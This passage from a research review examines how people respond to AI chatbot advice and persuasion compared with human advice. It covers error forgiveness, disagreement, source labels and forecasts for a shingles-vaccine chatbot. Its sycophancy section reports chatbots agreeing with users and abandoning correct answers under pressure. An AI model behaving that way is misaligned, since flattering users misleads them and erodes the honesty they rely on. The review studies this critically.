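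After the single piece of sensible advice, the average rating of the useless version rose from −33 to about 0. Landes and colleagues did not include a human adviser with an equally bad record, so we can't tell whether people forgive chatbots more readily than they forgive other people. Participants also knew they were testing an experimental system and may have expected its quality to vary.

### Good reasons and absurd ones

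In the third study, 663 people used the helpful version of AdviceAI and then saw it recommend the selfish option. It gave good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as that laptops are known to become sentient and may feel underappreciated if sold for only $200. People moved about 7 points toward the recommendation when it came with no reasons. The published averages imply that they moved about 10 points toward it when the reasons were good, but the difference between these two results could be due to chance. When the reasons were absurd, people moved about 7 points away from the recommendation.

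Compared with giving no reasons, absurd reasons lowered support for the recommendation by about 14 points, while good reasons raised it by perhaps 3. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether an answer seems good enough and, if nothing looks wrong, defer to the recommendation itself. They hadn't predicted that absurd reasons would push people away from the recommendation, and they advise caution about that result.

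The absurd reasons were also much easier to spot than most chatbot errors. People often fail to notice a wrong drug dose or an invented statistic in an otherwise well-written paragraph. Even Chanda's dermatologists often gave up a correct answer when the model's wrong one seemed to have a source behind it. If people judge each answer by whether anything looks wrong, a chatbot can make many errors before it loses influence.

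### Estimating the effect of errors

For the health department's shingles chatbot, the number of errors residents notice matters more than the number it makes. The department could have nurses count the errors in a sample of conversations and compare that with the number residents noticed. Suppose one user in ten notices an error in the first month, and noticing one makes a person 15 percentage points less likely to use the chatbot again, about the size of the drop in Study 3b. Overall use would fall by only 1.5 points. A chatbot that gives everyone the wrong clinic hours could lose far more users than one that misstates a side effect, because everyone who arrives to find the clinic closed will notice the error.

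Evidence is mixed on whether the size of an error matters. In *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, people responded to how large the AI's error was compared with a human's. But *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites research by Renier and colleagues in which people lost trust in algorithms faster than in humans, however serious the error was. Until someone settles this, it seems unsafe to assume that users will overlook small mistakes. Users' expectations probably matter too, so a department that advertises its chatbot as always accurate risks disappointing them.

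The content and timing of feedback also matter. Residents who get the shingles vaccine receive feedback months or years later, if at all. Those who never develop shingles can't tell whether the vaccine prevented it, and those who do may blame the chatbot even though its advice was sound. A decline in the chatbot's influence also doesn't prove that people have caught it in errors, since persuasion can fade over repeated conversations.

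A pilot should separately measure how many residents come back to the chatbot after noticing an error, and how far those who come back move toward its next recommendation. The forecasting experiments give a reason to expect fewer residents to come back, while the AdviceAI results suggest that those who do may move about as far as before.

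## What happens when the machine contradicts the person or another adviser

People may reject a chatbot's answer because it contradicts what they already think or what their doctor told them, even if they have never seen the chatbot make a mistake. A chatbot that agrees with them can make them more confident without changing their minds. An average weight on advice combines these situations, but a forecaster often needs to know about only one of them.

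### When the machine contradicts the person

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants looked at a table of grades, credits and family background, made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion and chose again. They switched to the AI's answer 42.9% of the time when it disagreed with their first choice, and abandoned their answer only 0.68% of the time when it agreed.

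An overall switching rate therefore depends heavily on how often the AI disagrees. If it disagrees on a third of the questions, people who behave this way will switch on about 15% of all questions, which makes them look much harder to influence than they are.

Participants switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong, so they had only a limited ability to tell good advice from bad. Explanations didn't reliably help. People were much more likely to switch with a written explanation than without one, but participants with no AI experience then switched about as often when the AI was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%). Spillner and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, so the subgroup figures are tentative. In another experiment, a short rationale made no detectable difference. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, gave 400 South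 Korean employees an AI's recommendation for investing a hypothetical pension. About 81% revised their portfolios, and those who did made about half of the suggested change on average.

People also pay less attention to an AI that agrees with them. In the student experiment, participants spent about half as long on their second choice when the AI agreed. To check whether people were reading, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation for one question, on which the AI had agreed with everyone, and 87% missed it.

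### Good advice that people don't take

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of evidence on disagreement. It combines ten datasets, with 41,809 choices by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. In those cases, people adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong.

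The cost of this stubbornness depends on how often each situation occurs. The published averages imply roughly the following for every 100 cases:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right at first | 56 | 13 |
| Person wrong at first | 21 | 10 |

People working alone would be right in 69 cases and the AI in 77. After seeing the advice, people would be right in about

56 + (0.34 × 21) + (0.80 × 13) ≈ 74.

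People gain 5 correct answers from the advice and would gain another 3 by always following it. They follow correct advice too rarely, but the average loss is modest because they also reject some of the AI's wrong advice. They lose more when the AI is much more accurate than they are. In one dataset, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time.

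Berger and colleagues propose that the person and the AI answer separately, with a second person breaking the tie if they disagree. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average, although it required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Across another 50,390 choices in which the AI explained its advice, separate answers did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally well in two, and worse in three. All three involved the hotel reviews, where a second person was little better than a coin flip at breaking ties.

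When the AI was right, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who had already given the opposite answer. People's attachment to their own answers may explain part of this gap, but we can't tell how much from this comparison, because everyone who disagreed with a correct AI had just got the question wrong, whereas the second person might have found it easy. The comparison also doesn't show that people resist machines in particular, since they tend to give too little weight to other people's advice as well.

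### How far apart the answers are

How much people revise their views also depends on how strongly the advice contradicts them. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, measured this with 377 Americans, who each judged 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, participants estimated the chance that the person was over 21, saw an AI's verdict of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their estimate.

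Participants barely changed their estimates when the AI confirmed a strong opinion. They moved about 8 points on average when it contradicted a mild opinion, and furthest when it contradicted a strong one. People who had put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less, and then saw "More likely Over 21", raised their average estimate from 2.5% to 31.8%. People who had been almost sure that someone was over 21 lowered their estimates by 20 points when the AI disagreed.

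The AI gave no number, so we can't calculate a weight directly. In one of the models that Kovach and colleagues fitted to the data, people read "More likely Over 21" as "at least 68% likely" and move 41% of the way there. Someone who starts at 2.5% should then move about 27 of the 65.5 points to 68%, and someone who starts at 45% should move about 9 of the 23 points. Both predictions are close to what people did. On this account, people who strongly disagree with an AI move more because they cover about the same share of a longer distance, not because they are more open to its advice.

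That share probably doesn't hold for every kind of advice. In the crowd-counting experiments by Bogert and colleagues, people gave less weight to advice that was twice the correct number, perhaps because it looked implausible. The faces experiment also measured opinions that people had typically formed in about four seconds. A resident who has refused vaccines for twenty years may have the same starting number on a slider as someone who has just guessed a stranger's age, but we shouldn't expect the same 29-point shift. (Whether chatbots can win over people who oppose a policy is a question for the persuasion experiments.)

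### When the machine contradicts a human expert

Larkin, Drummond Otten and Árvai (2022), in *Paging Dr. JARVIS!*, measured how much weight people give advice from a human expert or an AI when they hear from only one. About 1,000 Americans imagined either having a tumor that might spread or owning a portfolio dominated by oil and gas companies. They chose between acting immediately and waiting a year, rated their confidence, heard a recommendation and answered again. The table shows the average weight they gave the recommendation.

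| Scenario and recommendation | Human expert | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tumor, act now | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Tumor, wait | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Portfolio, act now | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Portfolio, wait | 0.28 | 0.23 |

The human adviser's lead over the AI was larger in medicine because people gave more weight to doctors than to financial advisers, while giving the AI about the same weight in both scenarios. A prediction of how much people will defer to a medical chatbot should therefore account for how much they trust their doctors, as well as what they think of AI.

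These results suggest that people would side with the doctor in a direct conflict, but what each adviser recommends also matters. Detjen, Densky and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Trusted for a Second Opinion?*, had 339 people decide whether to have a biopsy after breast cancer screening, with advice from both a doctor and an AI. When both recommended the biopsy, 99% chose it, and when both advised against it, 25% still did. It appears that 97% chose it when only the doctor recommended it, and 66% when only the AI did.

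If that reading is right, the physician had more influence than the AI, yet two-thirds of people overruled the physician when the AI recommended the biopsy. Detjen and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion. An unnecessary biopsy takes an afternoon and causes some worry, but skipping a necessary one could be fatal.

Madanay (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 Americans to imagine having a lung scan. When a radiologist working alone recommended a repeat scan in six months, 37% wanted a more thorough test immediately. The figure was 52% when an AI had recommended the immediate test and the radiologist still advised waiting. An AI that agreed with the radiologist made no difference, perhaps because people already assumed the radiologist was right.

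When the radiologist instead wanted immediate testing and the AI advised waiting, 64.5% followed the radiologist. Madanay concludes that patients may not penalize radiologists for being more aggressive than the AI. But the experiment had no group in which a radiologist working alone recommended immediate testing. If, for example, 80% would have followed that advice, then the AI's reassurance had a large effect. The experiment also had no second human radiologist, so any second opinion that mentioned a higher risk of cancer might have produced the 15-point rise in demand for immediate testing.

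People were more evenly divided about investments. Pal, Chua and Banerjee (2025), in *When algorithms and human experts contradict, whom do users follow?*, showed 804 people a stock that an algorithm rated "BUY" and a group of analysts rated "SELL", or the reverse. On a seven-point scale, people's intention to follow the advice averaged 3.98 for the algorithm and 3.73 for the analysts. People with a favorable attitude toward algorithms were much more willing to follow the algorithm (4.71 versus 2.98), but they reported that attitude after rating their intentions, which may have influenced it.

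A bigger problem with using these ratings to predict a choice is that people who were more willing to follow the algorithm also tended to be more willing to follow the analysts (a correlation of 0.37), although nobody could act on both recommendations. The ratings seem partly to measure a general willingness to take advice. To find out which adviser people would follow, researchers would have to make them buy or sell.

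Disagreement from a machine can also change what people think of the human adviser. In an experiment reported in *When AI Disagrees* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 135 Americans discussed their stress with "Dr. Alex", who recommended cognitive behavioral therapy and offered to get a second opinion from an AI assistant. When the assistant disagreed, people perceived more medical uncertainty, which lowered their trust in the doctor. When it agreed, they found the recommendation more credible but thought the doctor lazier. (Penn State's news article *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* links laziness to disagreement, but the paper's abstract links it to agreement.) Dr. Alex was itself a chatbot playing a doctor, and the effects depended on how human it seemed, so the results may not carry over to a doctor the patient has known for years.

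### When the machine agrees

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) defines it as "active affirmation of user views and reasoning", and compares a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presents several perspectives without taking sides. The neutral version is important because researchers who compare only a chatbot that agrees and one that argues can't tell whether the agreement or the arguing made the difference.

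Ordinary chatbots are already fairly sycophantic. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini with its default behavior and with instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. On one set of two-option questions, where a neutral model would match the user's stated view about half the time, the default version matched it 72% of the time and the objective version 55%. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the correct answer 82% of the time, the default version 60%, and the strongly sycophantic version 9%.

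Naveed and Fain then had 200 people talk with one of these versions about stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics. People trusted the objective version less than the default (3.73 versus 4.26 on a five-point scale) and were less satisfied with it. Making the chatbot more sycophantic than the default didn't clearly improve its ratings. Naveed and Fain had also told the objective version to stay respectful, but it may still have sounded colder, so we can't be sure that people disliked the disagreement itself.

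Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version of the chatbot, 9.7% with the strongly sycophantic version, 7.0% with the mildly sycophantic version and 3.6% with the default. The objective version's result fits the idea that agreement protects people from doubt, but the sycophantic versions fit it less neatly because confidence fell more often with them than with the default. Perhaps some people noticed that the chatbot would agree with anything. The average change in confidence didn't differ clearly between versions, and the overall test for falls in confidence narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.

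People trusted the objective version less, but they changed their opinions about as often with it (36% of discussions) as with the default (38%). The kind of change may have differed, though. People moved further from the neutral midpoint in 28% of discussions with the default and 19% with the objective version. They changed their answer without becoming more extreme in about 9% of discussions with the default and 17% with the objective version. Naveed and Fain report these shares only as descriptive figures, but the pattern is consistent with earlier work they cite by Rathje and colleagues, in which sycophantic political conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

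Agreement may also affect which adviser people use next. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a study of conflicts between people, participants considered a sycophantic model more capable and more moral, even though it could harm their judgment. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), when people chose AI advisers for new tasks, their preferences shifted toward those that had recommended the decision matching their own values. A chatbot that agrees with its users may therefore gain influence through repeated use, even if it changes nobody's mind in the first conversation. Naveed and Fain kept each person with the same version throughout, so they couldn't test whether early agreement makes people more likely to defer when the chatbot later disagrees. These results also don't show whether a label warning people about sycophancy would help.

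### Does disagreement cost a machine more than a person?

We can't tell from average deference how people respond when a machine contradicts them or another adviser. Suppose 100 residents rate their chance of getting the shingles vaccine from 0 to 100. Half start at 80 and half at 20. Either a nurse or a chatbot then recommends the vaccine, which we can treat as advice of 100.

| Adviser | Residents who start at 80 | Residents who start at 20 | Average weight |
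|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Weight 0.4, move to 88 | Weight 0.4, move to 52 | 0.4 |
| Chatbot | Weight 0.8, move to 96 | Weight 0, stay at 20 | 0.4 |

The nurse moves residents by 20 points on average and the chatbot by 8. The nurse also brings all 50 reluctant residents past the midpoint, while the chatbot only makes willing residents more certain. A study that reported only the average weight residents gave the advice would find no difference between the advisers.

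Larkin and colleagues averaged the results for people who already agreed with the advice together with those for people who disagreed. Someone who went from 80% to 90% sure of wanting surgery after hearing a recommendation for it counted as having moved halfway to the advice. So did someone who went from 80% sure of waiting to 60% sure of surgery. The published averages therefore can't show whether the AI's disadvantage was larger among people it contradicted, though the underlying data could.

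Few of the experiments covered here vary the source and also separate agreement from disagreement, and those that do don't settle whether disagreement reduces a machine's influence more than a person's. Vodrahalli and colleagues showed people the same advice with a human or computer icon, and found that whether it agreed with a person's first answer was one of the main influences on how they used it. That doesn't establish that disagreement reduced the influence of one icon more than the other. In the crowd-counting experiments, exaggerating the advice reduced its weight a little more when people thought it came from an algorithm, which hints that disagreement reduces a machine's influence more. In the wilderness experiment by Amiot and colleagues, by contrast, people gave up disputed answers more often when the adviser was labelled a chatbot, although the label may not have been the only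 reason.

For now, a forecaster shouldn't assume that contradicting people reduces a machine's influence more than a human's. The health department could test this by asking residents how likely they are to get the vaccine, then giving them all the same recommendation, randomly attributed to a nurse or the chatbot. This avoids advising a random half of them against the vaccine, which would be unethical. Among residents who were leaning against the vaccine, the difference between the two groups would show how much the chatbot's label helps or hurts when the advice is unwelcome.

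## How to turn findings about advice into predictions about persuasion

The simplest way to predict persuasion from the advice experiments is to treat the persuader's position as advice. Suppose a resident rates their chance of getting the shingles vaccine at 50 on a 100-point scale, and we count a message arguing for the vaccine as advice of 100. In the weight-guessing experiment by Logg and colleagues, people gave advice a weight of 0.45 when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from a person. With those weights, the resident would move 22.5 points if the message had a machine label and 15 points if it had a human one, a difference of 7.5 points.

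This forecast assumes that people respond to an argument about vaccination as they respond to an estimate of a stranger's weight. There are several reasons to doubt that, and they would shift the forecast in different directions.

### From advice to persuasion

*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical laboratory study of advice as a brief, numerical exchange with an anonymous stranger, often with payment for accuracy.

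People usually ask for everyday advice, but a campaign's message may reach them unasked. Someone who opens a chatbot to ask about shingles has already decided that its answer is worth reading, and may not have an opinion yet. Kämmer and colleagues report that people who hadn't made their own estimate before seeing advice ended up closer to it. An unrequested message should therefore move people less, and a machine label could reduce its effect further if the people who never ask chatbots also distrust them. But participants in most advice experiments had no say in whether they saw advice, so the results already leave out much of the effect of asking.

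Persuasion also takes longer than giving advice. In the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the median conversation about a policy lasted 14 minutes. An argument gives people reasons they can check, while they can judge a bare number by little except its source. Labelling a message as coming from a machine should therefore help or hurt it less in persuasion, and the quality of the message should matter more.

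Many persuasive messages concern values. Whether the shingles vaccine works is a question of fact, but whether nursing homes should require it for staff is partly a question about freedom and responsibility. People can't credit a machine with better data on freedom and responsibility, which should reduce any advantage it has. But a machine may seem more neutral if people expect human advocates to be partisan.

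*Advice as a form of social influence* (Rader, Larrick and Soll, 2017) treats people who take advice as trying to be accurate, with mixed success. Nobody pays voters for having the right opinion on a ballot measure, so they lose nothing by keeping a comfortable one, and persuasion should move them less than advice moves people who are trying to be accurate. But voters also have less reason to think hard about the arguments, so a label saying whether the arguments came from a machine or a person could sway them more.

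Finally, *Advice taking vs. combining opinions* (Milyavsky and Gvili, 2024) found in six experiments with 3,411 people that participants gave other people's estimates more weight when the researchers called them "advice" rather than "opinions". Milyavsky and Gvili attribute this to the assumption that someone who gives advice wants to help. A persuader whose goal is obvious should lose some of that extra weight.

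Research on advisers with conflicts of interest has found mixed reactions. According to Kämmer and colleagues, people may not discount biased advice enough, and in some experiments they followed it more after the adviser disclosed the conflict, because they took the disclosure as a sign of expertise or worried that refusing would signal distrust. In another experiment, people discounted good advice because the adviser had a conflict. A chatbot that recommends a vaccination might escape suspicion because it seems to have nothing to gain, or attract suspicion because people think of the company or campaign behind it.

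### When the source matters

Source credibility is how expert and trustworthy an audience believes a source to be. *The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) combined 53 sets of results from 4,502 people who received a message attributed to either a credible or a noncredible source. The credible source was more persuasive by d = 0.35 or 0.42, depending on the statistical method. In a second measurement, on average about two weeks later, the difference had fallen to between 0.21 and 0.23.

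The size of the effect depended on what people brought to the message:

| | Little or moderate knowledge | High knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No prior attitude | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Prior attitude | 0.33 | 0.24 |

On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, these effects range from about 6 to 19 points. They probably overstate the effect a machine label can have, because the studies compared sources chosen to differ sharply in credibility, and a nurse and a medical chatbot differ much less. Kumkale and colleagues also left out studies in which participants had found both sources equally credible.

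*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) proposes that people who are less willing or able to think carefully about arguments ("elaboration") rely more on simple cues, such as whether the source is an expert or how many arguments there are. The model also predicts that attitudes based on careful thought last longer and are a better guide to behavior.

The best-known test is Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman's *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), in which 145 University of Missouri students listened to a case for making seniors pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. The case contained either strong or weak arguments, and supposedly came from either a high school class or a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor. Students who thought the exam might begin the following year responded mainly to the quality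 of the arguments, while those who thought it might begin in ten years, after they had left, responded mainly to the source. The source's greater effect on the second group was only just statistically significant.

The review by Kumkale and colleagues suggests a limit to this theory. Knowledge clearly reduced the effect of the source only among people with no prior attitude. Among people who already had one, the difference in the source's effect (0.33 versus 0.24) could be due to chance. Labels should therefore matter most on unfamiliar topics, such as an obscure ballot measure, and little on abortion or gun control, even among voters who aren't paying much attention.

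Neither theory specifies whether a machine counts as a good source. The machine heuristic is a mental shortcut by which people assume that machines are objective and perform better than humans. *Machine heuristic* (2024) developed a seven-item scale for it and found that people associate machines with being expert, efficient and fair, but also rigid and superfluous. According to the underlying theory, as described in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), a sign that a machine made something brings these beliefs to mind before people examine the thing itself. The heuristic should make a chatbot more persuasive when it cites vaccine statistics, but the belief that machines are rigid could make it less persuasive when it advises a patient on chemotherapy.

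Recent evidence that the heuristic specifically favors machines is weak. In *Normalizing AI* (Jung, Piercy and Spence, 2026), 233 people saw a factual claim from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who endorsed the heuristic more strongly rated the source as more credible, but whether the source was human or AI made no clear difference overall. A difference appeared only in a post hoc analysis, among people who scored high on the heuristic. The scale used to measure the heuristic may partly measure how readily people believe any source.

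Persuasion knowledge is people's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them and of the methods being used. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, describe how people develop this knowledge and use it to cope with advertising and sales pitches. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, count both familiarity with common tactics and assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with them as persuasion knowledge. Someone who recognizes a sales pitch may silently argue back or discount the claims.

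Labeling a source as a machine doesn't necessarily make people recognize that it intends to persuade them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, point out that naming the source doesn't reveal its purpose, and that disclosure should change people's responses when it tells them about an intent they didn't already know of. "You are talking to an AI" and "this AI has instructions to change your mind" are therefore different treatments, and an experiment on one can't replace an experiment on the other. The first might make people less wary if they think chatbots only provide information.

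### Separating the label from the message

To test these ideas, researchers have to separate what people believe about the writer from what the writer wrote. Let Y(writer, label) be the average change in attitude after people read a message. Y(AI, human), for example, is the change when a chatbot wrote the message but people think a human did. The gap between an openly labeled chatbot and an openly labeled human then splits into two parts:

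Y(AI, AI) − Y(human, human) = [Y(AI, AI) − Y(AI, human)] + [Y(AI, human) − Y(human, human)].

The first bracketed difference is the label effect, because only the label changes. The second is the message effect, because the actual writer changes while everyone believes a human wrote the message.

Suppose the health department compares messages by its chatbot with messages by its nurses. This table shows three possible results, with invented figures in points on a 100-point scale.

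| Invented case | Y(AI, AI) | Y(AI, human) | Y(human, human) | Label effect | Message effect | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 13 | 8 | −3 | +5 | +2 |
| B | 10 | 7 | 8 | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 | +2 | +2 |

The chatbot beats the nurses by 2 points in all three cases. In case A, it writes better messages, but people are less persuaded by them because they come from a machine. In case B, it writes slightly worse messages, but people follow them more because they come from a machine. In case C, labeling the messages as a machine's makes no difference. You couldn't tell from the 2-point lead alone whether people were deferring to machines, resisting them or ignoring the label.

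Something like case A may have happened with legal advice. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes a study in which people who didn't know the source of the advice were more willing to act on a language model's than on a lawyer's. Labeling the source removed the difference. If the researchers had tested only labeled advice, they would have missed that the model's advantage in content and the effect of the labels roughly canceled out.

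A study that hides the source from everyone can't measure the effect of labeling it as human or AI. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell people whether they were chatting with a human or an AI, and didn't ask them to guess. Their comparison can show which persuader was more effective, but not whether people would defer more to one they knew was a machine. It may not fully isolate the effect of the messages either, since some people may have guessed from the near-instant replies that they were talking to an AI.

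Researchers can isolate the label effect by giving one message different labels. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) did this with AI-written messages that carried an AI label, a human label or no label. The human label is important because leaving the label off doesn't make people think a human wrote the message. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, almost everyone who talked to the unlabeled chatbot knew it was an AI.

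Another design deceives no one. In *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (2023), 142 young adults rated 15 AI-written messages and 15 human-written tweets about vaping, either with true labels or with none. If the gap in ratings between AI and human messages changes when the labels appear, the labels caused the change. But the design doesn't show how people would rate an AI-written message if they believed a human had written it, and showing both kinds together may make the labels more noticeable. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* cites an experiment with Airbnb profiles in which an AI label lowered trust only when people thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles.

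The label effect can also depend on the message. Suppose that in case A, a nurse's message with an AI label moves people 7 points. The AI label then reduces the effect of the nurse's message by 1 point and that of the chatbot's message by 3, perhaps because people are impressed by a long list of statistics from a nurse but expect one from a machine. Detecting this requires an experiment with all four combinations of writer and label.

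Asking people afterward how much they trusted the source doesn't isolate the effect of its label. In the exam experiment by Petty and colleagues, the prestigious source raised ratings of the speaker's qualifications from 5.7 to 6.8 on an 11-point scale, while strong arguments raised them from 4.9 to 7.6. A chatbot that argues well may earn high trust ratings even if its label had no effect.

Detecting label effects of a few points also requires large experiments. If individual changes in attitude have a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers need about 700 people per label to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect. A result of "no significant difference" from a study with 100 people per label is compatible with any of the three cases above.

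### Five predictions

The original forecast of 7.5 points now looks too high. In the review by Kumkale and colleagues, the source mattered about a third as much to knowledgeable people with a prior attitude as to people with neither knowledge nor a prior attitude. Scaling the forecast by the same proportion gives about 2.5 points. This adjustment is rough, because it applies a finding about attitudes and sources such as a Princeton professor to research on algorithms and estimates such as a stranger's weight, but it gives us a specific prediction to test. The prediction applies only when the machine is compared with an ordinary person, since the linguists in Osaka and the nurse in the health experiment did at least as well as the machine.

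Researchers should test the prediction about mistakes in two ways, by letting some people choose whether to talk to the chatbot again after seeing it make a mistake, and by assigning others to talk to it again regardless. People who choose to return are probably more forgiving than those who leave, so comparing their attitudes with those of other users would understate the damage from the mistake.

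Many of the relevant persuasion experiments have already been run, so the table shows what someone who had read only the advice research and the theories above should have expected. Except in the row on error exposure, each prediction is about the same message under different labels. A result counts against a prediction only if the study is large enough to rule out chance.

| Circumstance | Prediction | What would count against it |
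|---|---|---|
| Label | A machine label moves people about 2.5 points further than an ordinary person's label, and no further than an expert's. | A 95% confidence interval that excludes 2.5 points, or a clear advantage over the expert's label. |
| Domain | A machine label helps more, or hurts less, on questions of fact than on questions of value or personal choice. | The label has the same effect on both kinds of question, or does better on values and personal choices. |
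| Expertise | The gap between machine and human labels is smaller among people who know the topic well. | The gap is as large or larger among knowledgeable people. |
| Error exposure | Seeing a chatbot make mistakes makes fewer people choose to talk to it, but people assigned to talk to it still move at least half as far as they otherwise would. | Just as many people choose to talk to it, or those assigned to it move less than half as far. |
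| Disagreement | A machine label costs no more persuasion among people who start out opposed to the message than among people who lean toward it. | The label's effect is clearly more negative among opponents. |

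## Whether knowing that the persuader is a machine changes its effect

Researchers who vary only the label on a message's source have mostly compared machines with human experts, and have usually found little difference in persuasion. When one team compared a chatbot with less impressive humans, the human label was more persuasive, although the chatbot label had been predicted to be.

### The same message under three labels

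In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They picked policies that people rarely fight over, to leave room for persuasion, and corrected the factual errors in the messages. Some participants read that an expert AI model had generated the message, others that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest read nothing about the author.

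The messages shifted people's views by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. People who saw the AI label moved 1.0 point less than those who saw the human label (95% confidence interval from 2.9 less to 0.8 more) and 0.1 points more than those who saw no label (from 1.7 less to 2.0 more). Disbelief can't explain why these differences were so small, because 95% of the AI-label group and 89% of the human-label group believed the label.

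The result fits the prediction that a machine label would do no better than a human expert label. It doesn't show that the two are equally persuasive, since the interval includes a human advantage of almost 3 points, or 30% of the messages' average effect. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded the 86 people who didn't believe their label, the human advantage grew to 1.8 points, just short of statistical significance. The AI label also included credentials ("expert" and "trained in U.S. policy"), and a plain "written by AI" label might do worse.

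The gap between labels didn't clearly depend on people's party, education, experience with AI or knowledge of the policy. The results therefore didn't support the prediction that the gap would be smaller among knowledgeable people, but it was only one point to begin with, so it had little room to shrink. Older people reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one, by an estimated 3.1 points. Age was one of five characteristics the researchers tested, so this difference could be due to chance, but a health department writing to residents over 65 should take it seriously.

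### When people think the chatbot is a person

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people described a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that most experts reject, and then discussed it with a chatbot that argued against it. Some read that they would be talking to an AI, and others to an "expert". Confidence in the belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, and the label made no significant difference.

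Fewer people clearly believed the label this time. In the "expert" group, 45% later wrote something showing they thought they had talked to a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. If only the 45% believed the label, a 4-point effect of thinking the persuader was human would have produced a difference of only 1.8 points between the groups, which is easy to miss. But leaving out the people who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

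Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favor of no effect. A Bayes factor compares how well two models predict the data, and the losing model here had six extra terms (the label, the chatbot's tone and four interactions), so the figure measures the evidence against all six together. If each term contributed equally, the evidence against any one of them would be about 9 to 1, which is still fair evidence that the label mattered little.

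A newer experiment found that a chatbot was much less persuasive when it was labelled as an AI. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the US and UK with negative attitudes toward the COVID-19 vaccine and had them debate a conspiracy theory about the pandemic with a chatbot. The same chatbot was presented either as an AI or as a human (a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker). Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points with the AI label and 13 with a human one, a difference of 5.9 points before rounding (confidence interval 2.6 to 9.2).

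Ballot and colleagues had predicted the reverse because they expected people to see a machine as more neutral and less of a threat to their pride, but participants rated the supposed human as more neutral. This is the most direct evidence against the forecast that a message labelled as coming from a machine would have an effect 2.5 points larger than one labelled as coming from an ordinary person.

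The true gap between the labels may be smaller than 5.9 points. The researchers removed 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, all from the human-label group, which left about 180 people in that group. If the doubters had stayed in and hadn't changed their minds at all, the group's average drop would have been a little under 9 points, less than 2 points more than the AI-label group's. If they had moved as much as the AI-label group did, the gap would have been about 4 points. The human label also came with backstories and artificial delays, so the label wasn't the only difference between the groups.

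Other evidence doesn't settle the conflict. *Artificial Influence?* (Goel and colleagues) studied 1,690 Americans who held a false or unsupported belief. According to Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, the researchers presented the same chatbot as a human expert, as ChatGPT or as a layperson, and people became less certain of their beliefs in all three cases. According to Boissin and colleagues, the study found that the human expert label was more persuasive. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarizes Huang and Wang's meta-analysis of 121 experiments, which found no overall difference between AI and human communicators in their effect on attitudes.

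Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differs because health matters more to people personally, and because people have grown warier of chatbots. Either could be true, but their experiment also used humans with modest credentials and recruited only people who were already negative about the vaccine. For a chatbot that promotes the shingles vaccine, a reasonable starting estimate is that a human label would do 0 to 6 points better than an AI label. The higher figures are more plausible for residents who distrust vaccines.

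### A label on a chatbot that everyone recognizes

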